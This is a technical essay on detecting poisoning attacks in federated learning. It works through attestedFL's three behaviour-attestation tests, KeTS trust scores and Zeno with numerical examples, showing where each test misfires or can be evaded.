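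The four standard deviations come from earlier work by Fang and colleagues, who used them to estimate the range of individual weights in honest local models, assuming that those weights follow a normal distribution. That assumption doesn't cover how fast a local model should converge. attestedFL's reported accuracy gains don't show which rule the experiments used, so anyone trying to reproduce the experiments should check the code for the formula and the direction of the inequality.

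A consistent rule would reject workers that converge unusually slowly. The version below is a reconstruction, and Al Mallah and colleagues did not test it. Let $r_j$ be the weighted mean of worker $j$'s changes in distance, divided by the sum of the weights, and let $M$ be the median of these rates across the workers. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median of the differences between each worker's rate and $M$, ignoring signs. The server then rejects worker $j$ if

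$$r_j > M + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}$$

The factor 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the values are normally distributed. A few extreme values barely affect the median or the MAD, so those values can still be detected as outliers.

Suppose nine workers have rates of −0.22, −0.21, −0.20, −0.19, −0.19, −0.17, −0.16, −0.02 and 0.05, and the last two are erratic attackers. The median is −0.19 and the MAD is 0.02, so the cut-off is −0.07 and the server rejects only the two attackers. The mean is −0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.09. The printed rule, applied to the rates, would accept only workers below −0.50, so it would reject all nine. The reversed rule would reject only workers above 0.21, so it would accept all nine, including both attackers.

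The reconstructed rule is unreliable if half the workers or more are malicious, because they can move the median and the MAD to any value. It calculates each worker's rate from that worker's own history, but the final decision still depends on how the rate compares with other workers' rates. The printed rule also depends on such a comparison, since its mean and standard deviation come from all the workers. If more than half the workers have the same rate, the MAD is zero and the slightest difference leads to rejection, so the server should set a minimum MAD.

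### Why honest distances level off

The rules so far assume that honest workers keep converging. *On the Convergence of Local Descent Methods in Federated Learning* (2019) gives an identity that helps show when they stop. A local model equals the global model the worker started from, minus the sum of its training steps, each of which is the learning rate times a gradient. The distance between the two models is therefore zero only if the steps are all zero or cancel out.

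When workers have different data, a worker's steps don't vanish even after the global model has stopped moving. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and two honest workers, A with loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$ and B with loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-3)^2$. Their average loss is lowest at $w=2$, so the global model settles there. But each time the workers receive the global model, A's training still moves the weight toward 1 and B's moves it toward 3.

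With a learning rate of 0.1 and five local steps, each step covers a tenth of the remaining gap. A ends at 1.59 and B at 2.41. Their honest updates cancel out, so the average is 2 and the global model doesn't move. Each worker's distance is 0.41 in this round and every later one. Al Mallah and colleagues use the same cancellation when they derive the attacker's submission, but the sum of the updates can tend to zero even if the individual updates don't.

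The level at which the distance settles depends on the training settings as well as the data:

| Learning rate | Local steps | Distance once the global model has settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 |

If both workers' data favoured 2, all of these distances would be zero, at least without noise. In practice the gradients are noisy. *Flow* (2022), which concerns models tailored to individual workers, includes a bound that covers both effects:

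$$\mathbb{E}\lVert w^{K} - w^{0} \rVert^2 \le 6K^2\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla f(w_g) \rVert^2 + 3K\eta^2\sigma^2$$

Here $w^0$ is the model the worker starts from, $w^K$ is its local model after $K$ steps, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The gradient $\nabla f(w_g)$ measures how strongly the worker's own data would still change the global model $w_g$, and $\sigma^2$ measures the noise. With non-IID data, the first term stays above zero after the global model has settled. With a fixed learning rate, the second term stays above zero even if all workers have the same kind of data. The formula gives only an upper bound on the squared distance, so it doesn't prove that any particular worker's distance will level off. For A, the resulting bound on the distance is 1.22, about three times the actual value.

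An unusual worker settles at a much greater distance. Suppose the data of nine honest workers favours the value 2 and that of a tenth favours 12. The global model starts at 0 and eventually settles at 3. With five local steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the distances develop like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global model at the start of the round | 0 | 1.23 | 1.95 | 2.38 | 2.64 | 2.78 | 3 |
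| Distance of each of the nine | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Distance of the tenth worker | 4.91 | 4.41 | 4.11 | 3.94 | 3.84 | 3.77 | 3.69 |

A server that looked only at the size of the distance would wrongly flag the tenth worker, whose distance settles nine times as high as the others'. Using history avoids this mistake because the server can look at the trend instead, but the trend leads to a different mistake. From the third round on, the distances of the nine ordinary workers rise because the tenth worker is pulling the global model past the value they favour. The nine would then match attestedFL's description of a targeted attacker, whose distance rises.

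A single weight exaggerates this effect. In a network with millions of weights, the global model is unlikely to pass almost exactly through the point that one worker favours, so the distance usually won't drop to nearly zero, but it can still fall and then rise again.

The table would also look the same if the tenth worker were an attacker whose poisoned data favoured 12. The distance shows how strongly a worker's data disagrees with the global model, but not why.

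### Using the test while it still has something to measure

Once honest workers' distances have levelled off, their average rate of change is close to zero. An erratic attacker whose distance fluctuates around a fixed level also has an average rate close to zero, so the reconstructed rule cannot tell them apart. Worse, if most workers' rates cluster tightly around zero, the MAD is tiny, and an honest worker with slightly noisier data may exceed the cut-off by chance.

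The server should therefore use the convergence test only while the median rate is clearly negative. *On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning* (2021), which shares three authors with attestedFL, makes a related point about when to start the test, since the right length of the warm-up depends on the federation. The test is not useful against an attacker that waits until the rate levels off.

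Workers may also level off at different times. A worker with little data or an easy task may reach its final distance from the global model while the others are still getting closer. Its rate is then zero and theirs are negative, so the rule flags it. Requiring an unusually large distance as well as a slow rate would protect workers that settle close to the global model, including the harmless copier that returns the model unchanged, but not an honest worker that settles far away, like the tenth one in the example.

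Learning-rate decay hides all of this by shrinking every worker's distance. In the example with A and B, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts both distances from 0.41 to 0.05, although the global model hasn't moved and neither worker agrees with it any more than before. The distance of a worker training on poisoned data shrinks in the same way. If an attacker ignores the schedule, the test may seem to work better, because the honest workers' distances fall while the attacker's doesn't. But the test is then measuring whether a worker follows the schedule, and an attacker can easily do that. If the learning rate falls as $1/t$, the distance of an honest worker with unusual data eventually also falls roughly as $1/t$, like the attacker's distance in Al Mallah and colleagues' example.

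Dividing each distance by the learning rate and the number of local steps removes most of the effect. A's distance of 0.41 becomes 0.82, and its distance of 0.05 after the decay becomes 0.98. The true strength of the pull is 1 in both cases. The corrected values no longer show the false improvement. They rise slightly because shorter steps leave A closer to the global model, where its data pulls harder. This correction works this well only for plain gradient steps. Optimisers that rescale their steps or carry momentum from earlier steps need a different one.

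The server therefore has to store the learning rate and the number of steps with every distance. It usually sets the learning rate itself, but workers with more data may take more steps, and the server has to rely on the number they report. An attacker can make its corrected distance look smaller by claiming more steps than it took. Fixing the number of steps for all workers prevents this, but it doesn't stop an attacker from scaling its update to the expected length.

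## Measuring how far a worker's updates turn from one round to the next

An attacker can scale its update to any length, so attestedFL's second test, attestedFL-2, uses the direction of updates instead. A worker that trains on the same data every round should send submissions similar to its earlier ones, while a worker that invents its weights has no reason to. *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* adds that manipulating the direction of an update makes the attack less effective.

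This reasoning is about updates, but the paper's formula compares complete local models, so an attacker that sends random noise can pass. KeTS, the defence by Gangwal and colleagues, compares the updates themselves and did well against six strong attacks. But the angle between two updates is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, especially late in training.

### Comparing one local model with the next

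In each round the server calculates the cosine similarity between the worker's new local model and its previous one:

$$sim_j(t) = \frac{LM_j^{t}\{i\}\cdot LM_j^{t+1}\{i\}}{\lVert LM_j^{t}\{i\}\rVert\,\lVert LM_j^{t+1}\{i\}\rVert}$$

The $\{i\}$ means that the calculation uses only the output layer's weights. Al Mallah and colleagues chose this layer because its weights map directly to the network's output probabilities. Using only this layer also keeps the calculation small, and in their measurements attestedFL-2 slowed training less than either of the other tests.

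Comparing only the output layer leaves most of the model unchecked. In the MNIST network, that layer holds a little over 300 of the 25,450 weights. An attacker that edits its update directly can train honestly, keep the output layer and fill the other layers with noise, and its cosine similarity would be the same as an honest worker's.

A single comparison is unreliable because submissions vary from round to round, so the server collects the values in a window and looks for a pattern. Al Mallah and colleagues expect an honest worker's values to rise as training advances and an untargeted attacker's to fall. In the experiment on recognising how people travel, the values they plotted for eight honest workers stayed between 0.95 and 1, while those for one attacker were spread between 0 and 1.

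The pseudocode contradicts both the text and the plot because it accepts a worker if the values in its window tend toward 0. Taken literally, this condition would reject all eight honest workers and might accept the attacker. It may have been carried over by mistake from the held-out test, where the pseudocode applies it to changes in a worker's error, which should approach 0. The condition would also make sense if the values were angles, because a cosine of 1 corresponds to an angle of 0.

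The plot doesn't support a test for rising values either. Honest workers whose cosines are already between 0.95 and 1 have almost no room for an increase, and a worker that stays at 0.99 throughout would fail the test. Honest and malicious workers differ in how high their cosines are and how much they scatter. A server could average each worker's cosines over the window and reject workers whose average is too low, though Al Mallah and colleagues did not test this rule.

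### Why small false updates pass

Two successive local models usually have a cosine close to 1 whatever the worker does, because most of their weights barely move in one round. Suppose the output-layer weights form a vector of length 10, and the worker's next local model differs from it by 0.5 at a right angle. The cosine is

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 0.5^2}} = 0.999$$

To bring it down to 0.95, the bottom of the range for honest workers, the change would have to be 3.3, about a third of the length of the whole vector.

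Suppose the global model has length 10 and does not change for two rounds. In each round a worker adds an update of length 0.5 at a right angle to the model. The table compares the results for different directions of the second update.

| Direction of the second update | Cosine of the two local models | Cosine of the two updates |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 1.000 | 1 |
| At a right angle to the first | 0.998 | 0 |
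| Opposite to the first | 0.995 | −1 |

A worker that reverses the direction of its update still scores 0.995, well within the honest range. One that sends fresh random noise every round scores about 0.998. Noise would lower the cosine of the models to 0.5 only if it were as long as the global model, which is 20 times as long as the updates in the table. The attacker in the travel experiment probably scored so low because its weights were very far from the global model's.

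This is a serious problem, because attestedFL-2 is supposed to catch attackers that keep their updates short enough to pass the distance test. The shorter an attacker's updates are, the closer its cosine gets to 1. Honest workers' cosines are expected to rise for the same reason. As training settles, their updates shrink and successive models become more alike, which the distance test already measures.

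The test does catch attackers that send very large submissions. The size of these submissions may explain why Al Mallah and colleagues found that the attacker's successive models became less and less alike in a targeted attack on MNIST, even though their method assumes that a targeted attacker keeps heading for one goal. An attacker that wants to install the malicious model $MM$ in a federation of ten workers submits about $10MM - 9GM$, where $GM$ is the current global model. Whenever the global model moves, the submission moves nine times as far in the opposite direction, so the attacker's models can differ a lot even though its goal never changes.

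The server can fix this by subtracting the global model each worker started from before calculating the cosine. The pseudocode already describes a worker's history as pairs of local and global models, so the server would have the necessary data. A threshold borrowed from another paper may still be unsuitable if that paper compares different vectors. For example, *Secure Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering* (2023) compares the last layer of the global model with the last layer of a worker's update. In that paper, this cosine is expected to fall during training for honest workers and rise for malicious ones.

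### Signal and noise in two updates

The cosine of two successive updates depends on how much of each update comes from the worker's data as a whole and how much comes from the random choice of examples in that round. Write the updates as

$$u_1 = s + e_1, \qquad u_2 = s + e_2$$

where $s$ is the part they share, with length $a$, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent noise, each of length $b$. In a model with many weights, independent random vectors are almost at right angles to each other and to $s$. Their products are then close to zero, so $u_1 \cdot u_2$ is about $a^2$ and each update has a length of about $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. This gives

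$$\cos(u_1, u_2) \approx \frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the cosine is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.80. If the shared part $a$ shrinks to 0.2 and the noise $b$ stays the same, the cosine falls to 0.04 ÷ 0.29 = 0.14, even though the worker is training just as honestly.

The number of local steps also affects the cosine. Taking ten times as many steps makes the shared part about ten times longer, as long as the data keeps pushing the model in the same direction, while independent noise grows only by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. The worker's cosine of 0.14 would then rise to about 0.62. This is another reason to fix the number of steps for all workers, along with the batch size. The learning rate matters less here than in the distance test, because it scales the signal and the noise by the same factor.

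Individual cosines also scatter around the value in the formula. If the noise spreads evenly over $d$ independent directions, the cosine between two pure-noise updates has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For the 5,130 output-layer weights of ResNet-18, that is 0.014. But the noise in real training can be concentrated in far fewer directions. With 100 directions, the standard deviation is 0.1, and an honest worker with an expected cosine of 0.14 gets a negative cosine about 8% of the time.

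Averaging the cosines over a window of rounds greatly reduces this scatter. The average of ten varies by only about 0.03, so the server can distinguish 0.14 from 0 quite reliably. This supports attestedFL-2's decision to judge a pattern over many rounds, even though its formula compares the wrong vectors. *STAR-FL* reduces noise in another way, by comparing each new update with a running average of the worker's past updates.

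### When honest updates look erratic

A window can't help if the shared part disappears. If all workers have similar data, their data pulls the global model strongly toward the same improvements early on, while the model is still poor, so $a$ is large and successive updates point the same way. As the model comes to fit the data, this pull weakens, but the noise doesn't if the learning rate and batch size are fixed. Honest workers' cosines then fall toward 0, the value expected from a worker that sends random numbers.

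Unusual data has the opposite effect. In the earlier example with nine ordinary workers and an unusual tenth, all ten kept sending updates after the global model had settled. Suppose the same pulls occur in a large network, with added noise of length 0.5:

| Worker | Shared part | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| One whose data agrees fully with the global model | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the nine | 0.41 | 0.40 |
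| The tenth | 3.69 | 0.98 |

The worker whose updates differ most from the others' is also the one whose updates turn least between rounds, so this test is less likely to flag it than peer comparison is. But the server may flag ordinary workers instead.

*Secure-CHG* (2026) describes the same loss of signal in a test that measures the cosine between each update and the average update. Late in training, the average shrinks toward random noise around zero, and tiny disturbances can change the cosine a lot. If an attacker's updates imitate this noise, about half of them and about half of the honest ones have a negative cosine. Such an attacker does little harm unless it also hides a small constant push in the noise.

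*STDLens* (2023), which protects federated object detection, makes the opposite assumption. It also measures how much each worker's submissions change between rounds, but it treats the group with the smaller changes as suspicious, because in its data the malicious workers' submissions changed significantly less than those of honest workers. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that the honest workers keep undoing the attacker's progress toward its goal. The attacker's updates would then keep pushing the model toward that goal just as strongly, while the honest workers' push weakens.

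A low cosine between a worker's successive updates may come from fabricated updates or from an honest worker with little left to learn, and a high one may come from unusual data or from poisoned data. The length of the updates helps when the cosine is low, because a short random update can't move the global model far, but it doesn't help when the cosine is high. Before excluding any worker for a low cosine, a server should at least check whether most workers' cosines are still clearly above 0.

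### How KeTS turns the angle into a trust score

KeTS makes nearly the same assumption as attestedFL. Gangwal and colleagues expect an honest worker's updates to keep moving the model toward fitting that worker's data. An attacker solves a new optimisation problem every round to do as much damage as it can without getting caught, so its updates should change inconsistently.

Every worker starts with a trust score of 1, and the server samples workers with higher scores more often. It compares each worker's new update $u^t$ with that worker's previous one. Let $S$ be their cosine similarity. The penalty is

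$$P = \begin{cases} (1 - S) + \lVert u^t - u^{t-1} \rVert & \text{if } S \ge 0 \\ T^{t-1}/\beta & \text{if } S < 0 \end{cases}$$

and the new trust score is

$$T^t = \max(0,\; T^{t-1} - \beta P)$$

The step $\beta$ is 0.1 in most of the experiments. If worker A from the toy example sends (0.4, 0.2) and then (0.2, −0.1), the cosine is 0.6 and the two updates are 0.36 apart. The penalty is 0.76, so A's trust score drops from 1 to 0.92.

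When the cosine is negative, the formula subtracts the worker's whole remaining score. The server never again samples a worker whose score is 0, so a single turn of more than 90 degrees permanently excludes the worker.

The server also uses kernel density estimation to decide which of the remaining workers to trust in the current round. It places a small bell-shaped bump on each worker's trust score and adds up the bumps to form a smooth curve. The curve has peaks where many scores lie close together and valleys in the gaps between groups. The server keeps only the workers whose scores lie above the highest valley and averages their updates in the usual way.

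Suppose five workers have trust scores of 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.55 and 0.50. With bumps of standard deviation 0.05, the curve has a valley at about 0.71, so the server accepts the first three workers without needing to know how many attackers there are. KeTS chooses the width of the bumps from the distances between the scores in each round. If all the scores are close together, there may be no valley, and the published rule then gives no cut-off. Accepting everyone is the sensible choice in that case.

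The server calculates each score from one worker's history, but this last step compares workers again, so a score of 0.6 may pass or fail depending on the other workers' scores.

### A score that can only fall

Trust scores in KeTS never rise, so penalties accumulate throughout training. With $\beta = 0.1$, a worker's score reaches 0 once its penalties add up to 10, however many rounds that takes. A mean penalty of 0.2 lowers the score by 0.02 per scored update, so the score reaches 0 after 50 of them. An honest worker with that mean penalty would finish a 50-round experiment with a score just above 0, because the first round has no earlier update to compare and at most 49 updates are scored. Over 500 rounds, the mean penalty would have to stay below about 0.02.

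Noise also lowers an honest worker's trust score. For two updates with the same shared part and noise of length $b$, the distance between them is about $1.41b$. The honest worker with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ has a cosine of 0.80, so its penalty is 0.20 + 0.71 = 0.91 and its trust score reaches 0 on the 12th scored update. If the learning rate were ten times smaller, all the updates would be ten times shorter. The cosine would still be 0.80, but the penalty would drop to 0.27 and the score would reach 0 on the 37th scored update. Someone who copies the step of 0.1 into another system therefore has to check the typical penalty first. Dividing the distance by the typical length of an update would remove the dependence on the learning rate, but the result would be a different method from KeTS and would need new tests.

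Newcomers cause a problem because they start with a score of 1. Suppose the honest workers in a long-running federation have scores of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58 when a new worker joins. With the same bump width as before, the highest valley is at about 0.81, so the server accepts only the newcomer. An attacker that can register again would benefit. The problem didn't arise in the experiments because all workers joined at the start and the server sampled them all in the first round. Giving newcomers the median score of the existing workers would be a simple fix.

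Permanently excluding a worker for a negative cosine is risky late in training. In the earlier calculation, an honest worker had an 8% chance of a negative cosine in each comparison. If the comparisons were independent, it would have about a 98% chance of being excluded within 49 comparisons.

Honest workers' updates may reverse direction even without noise. In the example with ten workers, the nine ordinary workers' updates changed sign when the global model moved past the value they favoured, so KeTS would have excluded all nine and kept only the tenth. A complete reversal is much less likely in a real network, but the example shows why a server should look at several comparisons before permanently excluding a worker.

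### What the KeTS experiments found

Gangwal and colleagues used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing in ten classes) with 100 workers, 20 of them attackers. The server sampled 80 workers in each of 50 rounds, and each sampled worker made five passes over its data. To make the data non-IID, they split each class among the workers in random shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with a setting of 0.5, where lower settings make the shares more uneven. They also tested CIFAR-10 with 50 workers and a more even split (a setting of 2.0), and KDD-CUP-1999, a set of network-intrusion records. All results are averages of ten runs.

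The attackers could see every honest worker's update before writing their own. Two of the six attacks, Krum-Attack and Trim-Attack, are designed to push the global model as far as possible against its normal direction when the server uses Krum, the trimmed mean or the median. The other four are two versions each of Min-Max and Min-Sum. Min-Max limits the largest distance between the malicious update and any honest update, while Min-Sum limits the sum of the squared distances.

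| Dataset | Plain averaging, no attack | KeTS, no attack | KeTS under any of the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83.77% | 83.67% | above 82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 71.37% | 71.23% | above 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.29% | 62.17% | above 60% |
| KDD-CUP-1999 | 97.20% | 97.13% | above 97% |

KeTS lost almost no accuracy when there was no attack, except for about one percentage point on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and KDD-CUP-1999, it also kept nearly all its accuracy under attack. The bound for Fashion-MNIST allows a loss of up to 11 points. KeTS beat Krum, the trimmed mean and the median in every case. It also beat FLTrust, in which the server trains on a small clean dataset and weights each worker by the cosine between the worker's update and the server's. FLTrust matched KeTS on MNIST only when the server had more than 2,000 examples, over three times as many as a worker had.

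The measurements of individual workers mostly agreed with the premise. Honest workers' successive updates had cosines near 1 and were close together. Attackers' cosines fell below 0 or fluctuated, and their trust scores dropped sharply. The scores fell most slowly under the version of Min-Max that pushes directly against the average honest update, probably because the attackers' direction depends on that average and so stays fairly consistent as long as the honest workers' updates do.

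Gangwal and colleagues also tested attackers that behaved honestly at first. The attackers' first false update had a negative cosine similarity with the honest one before it, and their trust scores immediately fell to 0. The same happened to attackers that switched to honest training. This is good for security, but a hospital's score might also fall to 0 after it corrects mislabelled images.

The model's 84% accuracy on MNIST is a reason for caution. Networks of this kind usually exceed 97% when fully trained, so the model still had a lot to learn. Honest workers' updates were probably still large and steady in direction, which is when comparing successive updates works best. The experiments don't show how many honest workers KeTS would exclude after several hundred more rounds. Even for the 50 rounds they ran, accuracy alone isn't enough to tell how many it excluded, because a model may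 lose little accuracy when the server leaves out workers whose data resembles that of others.

### Attacks with a steady direction

Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge that KeTS can miss data poisoning. In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels in a dataset before training starts and then trains on it normally. The false labels are the same in every round, so the updates are as consistent as an honest worker's.

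An untargeted attacker can achieve the same consistency without touching its data. In sign flipping, it trains honestly and then reverses the update, sending $-u$ instead of $u$. The cosine doesn't change, because

$$(-u_1)\cdot(-u_2) = u_1 \cdot u_2$$

and the lengths stay the same. The distance between the two updates doesn't change either. For the same sequence of honestly computed updates, KeTS therefore gives the attacker exactly the trust score it would give an honest worker. This also refutes the idea that an effective attacker has to keep changing direction.

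A further test on Fashion-MNIST shows how much this matters. It used the milder Dirichlet setting of 2.0 and 80 workers, all of which took part in each of the 80 rounds.

| Defence | Label flipping | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 69.18% | 59.54% |
| FLTrust | 65.13% | 65.07% |
| KeTS | 60.47% | 30.00% |
| KeTSv2 | 72.20% | 73.16% |

KeTS did worse than the median against both attacks, and under sign flipping it reached less than half the accuracy of FLTrust. KeTSv2 extends KeTS with a second check on the workers that pass the trust test. It compares each worker's update with a running average of past changes to the global model and discards updates whose cosine similarity to that average is below a threshold. This works well, but it assumes that fewer than half the workers are attackers. Because the average reflects the federation as a whole, an honest worker with very unusual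 data could also fail the check.

An attacker could also turn its updates gradually. Suppose it starts from an honest update of length 0.5 and rotates it by 10 degrees every round. Consecutive updates then have a cosine of 0.985 and a distance of 0.09, so the penalty is only about 0.10 per round. After 18 rounds the update points in the opposite direction, and the attacker has lost 0.18 of its trust score. The honest but noisy worker with a penalty of 0.91 loses that much in two rounds. Gangwal and colleagues did not test this attack.

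Comparing updates that are farther apart would expose the rotation. After ten rounds the attacker's updates have turned 100 degrees, so the cosine between its newest update and the one from ten rounds earlier is −0.17. The server has to keep each worker's last ten updates, or at least their output layers, to make this comparison. It also has to allow for honest workers' updates turning over the same period, since the global model they start from has changed too.

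## Comparing a worker's accuracy with its own earlier accuracy on held-out data

Sign flipping gets past the angle test because a reversed update is just as long and just as consistent as an honest one. It should be easier to catch by trying out the model, since reversed training ought to produce more mistakes. attestedFL's third test, attestedFL-3, works this way. The server runs every local model on its small held-out set and records how each worker's error changes:

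$$E_j^{t+1} - E_j^t$$

Here $E_j^{t+1}$ is the share of held-out items that worker $j$'s new local model gets wrong, and $E_j^t$ is the share for its previous local model. A positive result means the new model is less accurate on these items than the previous one.

Comparing a worker's accuracy with its own earlier accuracy gives more direct evidence than a distance or an angle. But a small held-out set can't reveal small changes in accuracy, and because every worker starts from the same global model, an attack that damages that model lowers honest workers' accuracy too.

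### Why only a decline counts

*Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* compares each worker with its own past because workers train on different data. A hospital with unusual patients may always produce local models that do badly on the server's data, and Al Mallah and colleagues want the server to accept them anyway.

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) compares workers with each other instead. The server measures every local model's loss on a trusted dataset, splits the workers into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and averages only the low-loss group's models. This method needs just one honest worker besides the server, but it assumes that honest workers have similar data. The unusual hospital could end up in the high-loss group every round. The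 server also splits the workers when nobody is attacking, so it would discard honest workers' models.

Under attestedFL-3, the server treats a worker as unreliable only if its performance declines. The server keeps a worker whose error stays the same, because the held-out set may not be diverse enough to show what the worker has learned.

The pseudocode uses a different rule, which accepts a worker if the changes in its error tend toward 0, regardless of how large the error is. The table applies both rules to three invented workers.

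| Worker | Error in five rounds | Changes (points) | Only a decline counts | Pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and still learning | 60%, 50%, 43%, 38%, 35% | −10, −7, −5, −3 | accept | reject until progress slows |
| Sends invented weights from the start | 90% every time | 0, 0, 0, 0 | accept | accept |
| Starts attacking in the third round | 35%, 33%, 90%, 90%, 90% | −2, +57, 0, 0 | reject | accept |

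The pseudocode misclassifies all three workers. The decline rule classifies the first and third correctly but accepts the second, whose accuracy was never good. It also catches the third only while the jump from 33% to 90% is still in the window, so the server has to keep the worker excluded after that or compare it with its best earlier result. In the travel experiment, the attacks began after round 30, 130 or 190, so the attackers presumably had earlier honest results to compare against.

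The paper also calls a worker unreliable if the changes "increase over time". Taken literally, this would exclude the honest worker in the table, whose changes rise from −10 to −3 as its progress slows. The plain version of the test, in which only a clear rise in error counts against a worker, is the better one to implement.

### What the server tests on

The server may not have data from the same source as the workers, so Al Mallah and colleagues use a quasi-validation set, an idea from *Justinian's GAAvernor* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). This is a set of labelled examples whose distribution is similar to that of the real data but not necessarily identical. In one of Pan and colleagues' experiments, workers held restaurant reviews from ten US states and the server used reviews from a region outside those ten. In another, workers held descriptions of medical treatments and the server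 used some from Alaska.

These sets contained fewer than ten examples, which sounds far too few. It was enough because Pan and colleagues used them for a different purpose. Their server runs a reinforcement-learning agent that decides how much weight each worker's submission gets. After each round, the agent's reward is the amount by which the global model's loss on the quasi-validation set has fallen:

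$$R_t = f_B(\theta_t) - f_B(\theta_{t+1})$$

where $\theta_t$ is the global model in round $t$ and $f_B$ is its loss on the set $B$. One reward may be very noisy, but the agent learns from many of them. On the restaurant reviews, the final accuracy was close to the best achievable whether the set contained one example or a thousand, although training was slower and less stable with the smaller sets.

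attestedFL-3 has to judge individual workers, and it uses error instead of loss. With ten examples, a worker's error can only change in steps of 10 percentage points.

### How small a change the server can detect

The travel dataset has 87 trips in its test set. Suppose the server's held-out set is the same size and a local model gets 20% of it wrong. The standard error of that measurement, which is the typical difference between it and the model's true error rate, is

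$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{87}} = 0.043$$

or 4.3 percentage points. If the server tested two successive models on different sets of 87 trips, the standard error of the difference between them would be 6.1 points.

Testing both models on the same trips is more precise, because most trips are easy or hard for both. Only the trips that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If there are 8 of these and neither model is really better, each is equally likely to favour either model. The standard error of the difference is then

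$$\frac{\sqrt{8}}{87} = 0.033$$

or 3.3 points. That is still more than an honest worker's error is likely to change in one round of late training. If the server flagged every rise in error, however small, it would flag this worker in 36% of rounds, even though the worker isn't getting any worse.

To find out how many items the server needs, let $d$ be the share of items on which exactly one of the two models is right, and let $\delta$ be the change it wants to detect. The standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ items, so the server needs

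$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2\, d}{\delta^2}$$

As before, $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate and $1-\beta$ is the chance of detecting a real change. In the example $d$ is 8/87, or 0.092. For a decline of 2 points, a false-alarm rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detection, this gives

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 0.092}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}400$$

That is 16 times the size of the travel test set. With 50 honest workers, a 5% false-alarm rate also means two or three false alarms every round. Lowering the rate to 0.1% raises the requirement to about 3,600 items. If successive models differ on only 3% of the items, as they might late in training, about 460 items are enough at the 5% rate.

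Averaging the changes over a window has limited benefit because, as with the distances, the average depends only on the first and last values. It is better to average the errors over several early rounds and several late ones and compare the two averages. This reduces the effect of items that flip back and forth, but it still doesn't measure how a model does on kinds of trips that aren't among the 87.

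A large drop in performance is much easier to detect. A jump in an attacker's error from 20% to 60% is about twelve standard errors, so 87 items are plenty. In the travel experiment, Al Mallah and colleagues found larger changes in error for attackers than for honest workers. In their targeted attack on MNIST, attestedFL-3 caught the attacker in every round, while the convergence test hardly helped. These results don't show whether the test would detect an attacker that lowers the model's accuracy by only a percentage point or two at a time.

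### When the global model gets worse

A local model's accuracy depends on both the worker's training and the global model the worker started from. Suppose an honest worker trains a global model from 80% to 82% accuracy on the held-out set. The server then fails to block an attack, and the global model's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. In the next round, the honest worker trains it from 70% to 74%. The worker's local model is 8 points less accurate than its previous one, so attestedFL-3 counts this against the worker, even though its training raised the global model's accuracy by 4 points.

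Every honest worker is in the same position, but the attacker might not be, because its local models were already poor and may not have got worse. A server that followed the rule strictly could exclude the honest workers and keep the attacker.

The server can also wrongly accept an attacker, because the attacker's local models may improve as honest workers improve the global model. Suppose a sign flipper receives a global model with 70% accuracy and returns one with 68%. In the next round it receives one with 75% and returns one with 73%. The server accepts it because its accuracy rose by 5 points, even though it made the model it received 2 points worse in both rounds.

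A better measure is the worker's gain over the model it received:

$$G_j(t) = E(GM^t) - E(LM_j^{t+1})$$

where $E$ is the error on the held-out set, $GM^t$ is the global model the server sent out and $LM_j^{t+1}$ is the local model that came back.

| Worker | Accuracy of the global model it received | Accuracy of its local model | Change from its own past | Gain over the model received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
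| Honest, after an attack | 80%, then 70% | 82%, then 74% | −8 | +2, then +4 |
| Sign flipper, during normal progress | 70%, then 75% | 68%, then 73% | +5 | −2, then −2 |

attestedFL doesn't use this measure, but an older method does something very close. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, give each submission the score

$$f_r(x) - f_r(x - \gamma u) - \rho \lVert u \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the current global model, $u$ is the worker's gradient, $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $f_r$ is the loss on a few held-out examples. The first two terms measure how much the loss falls if the server applies this worker's gradient alone. The last term, with a small constant $\rho$, penalises large gradients, because a small false gradient does less harm and is easier for honest workers to cancel out.

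The server then drops the $b$ submissions with the lowest scores and averages the rest. The method needs only one honest worker, but $b$ must be at least the number of attackers, so someone still has to estimate that number. In tests with 20 workers on CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues used only four held-out images per round, and their method converged better than Krum and the median when most workers were faulty.

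The scores are used only to rank workers within a round. A server that stored them could also judge each worker over many rounds. If it drew new test items each round, the noise would average out, and sixteen rounds of 87 items would give about the same precision as one round of 1,400. This requires a large enough pool of labelled data, since testing on the same 87 items sixteen times adds little information.

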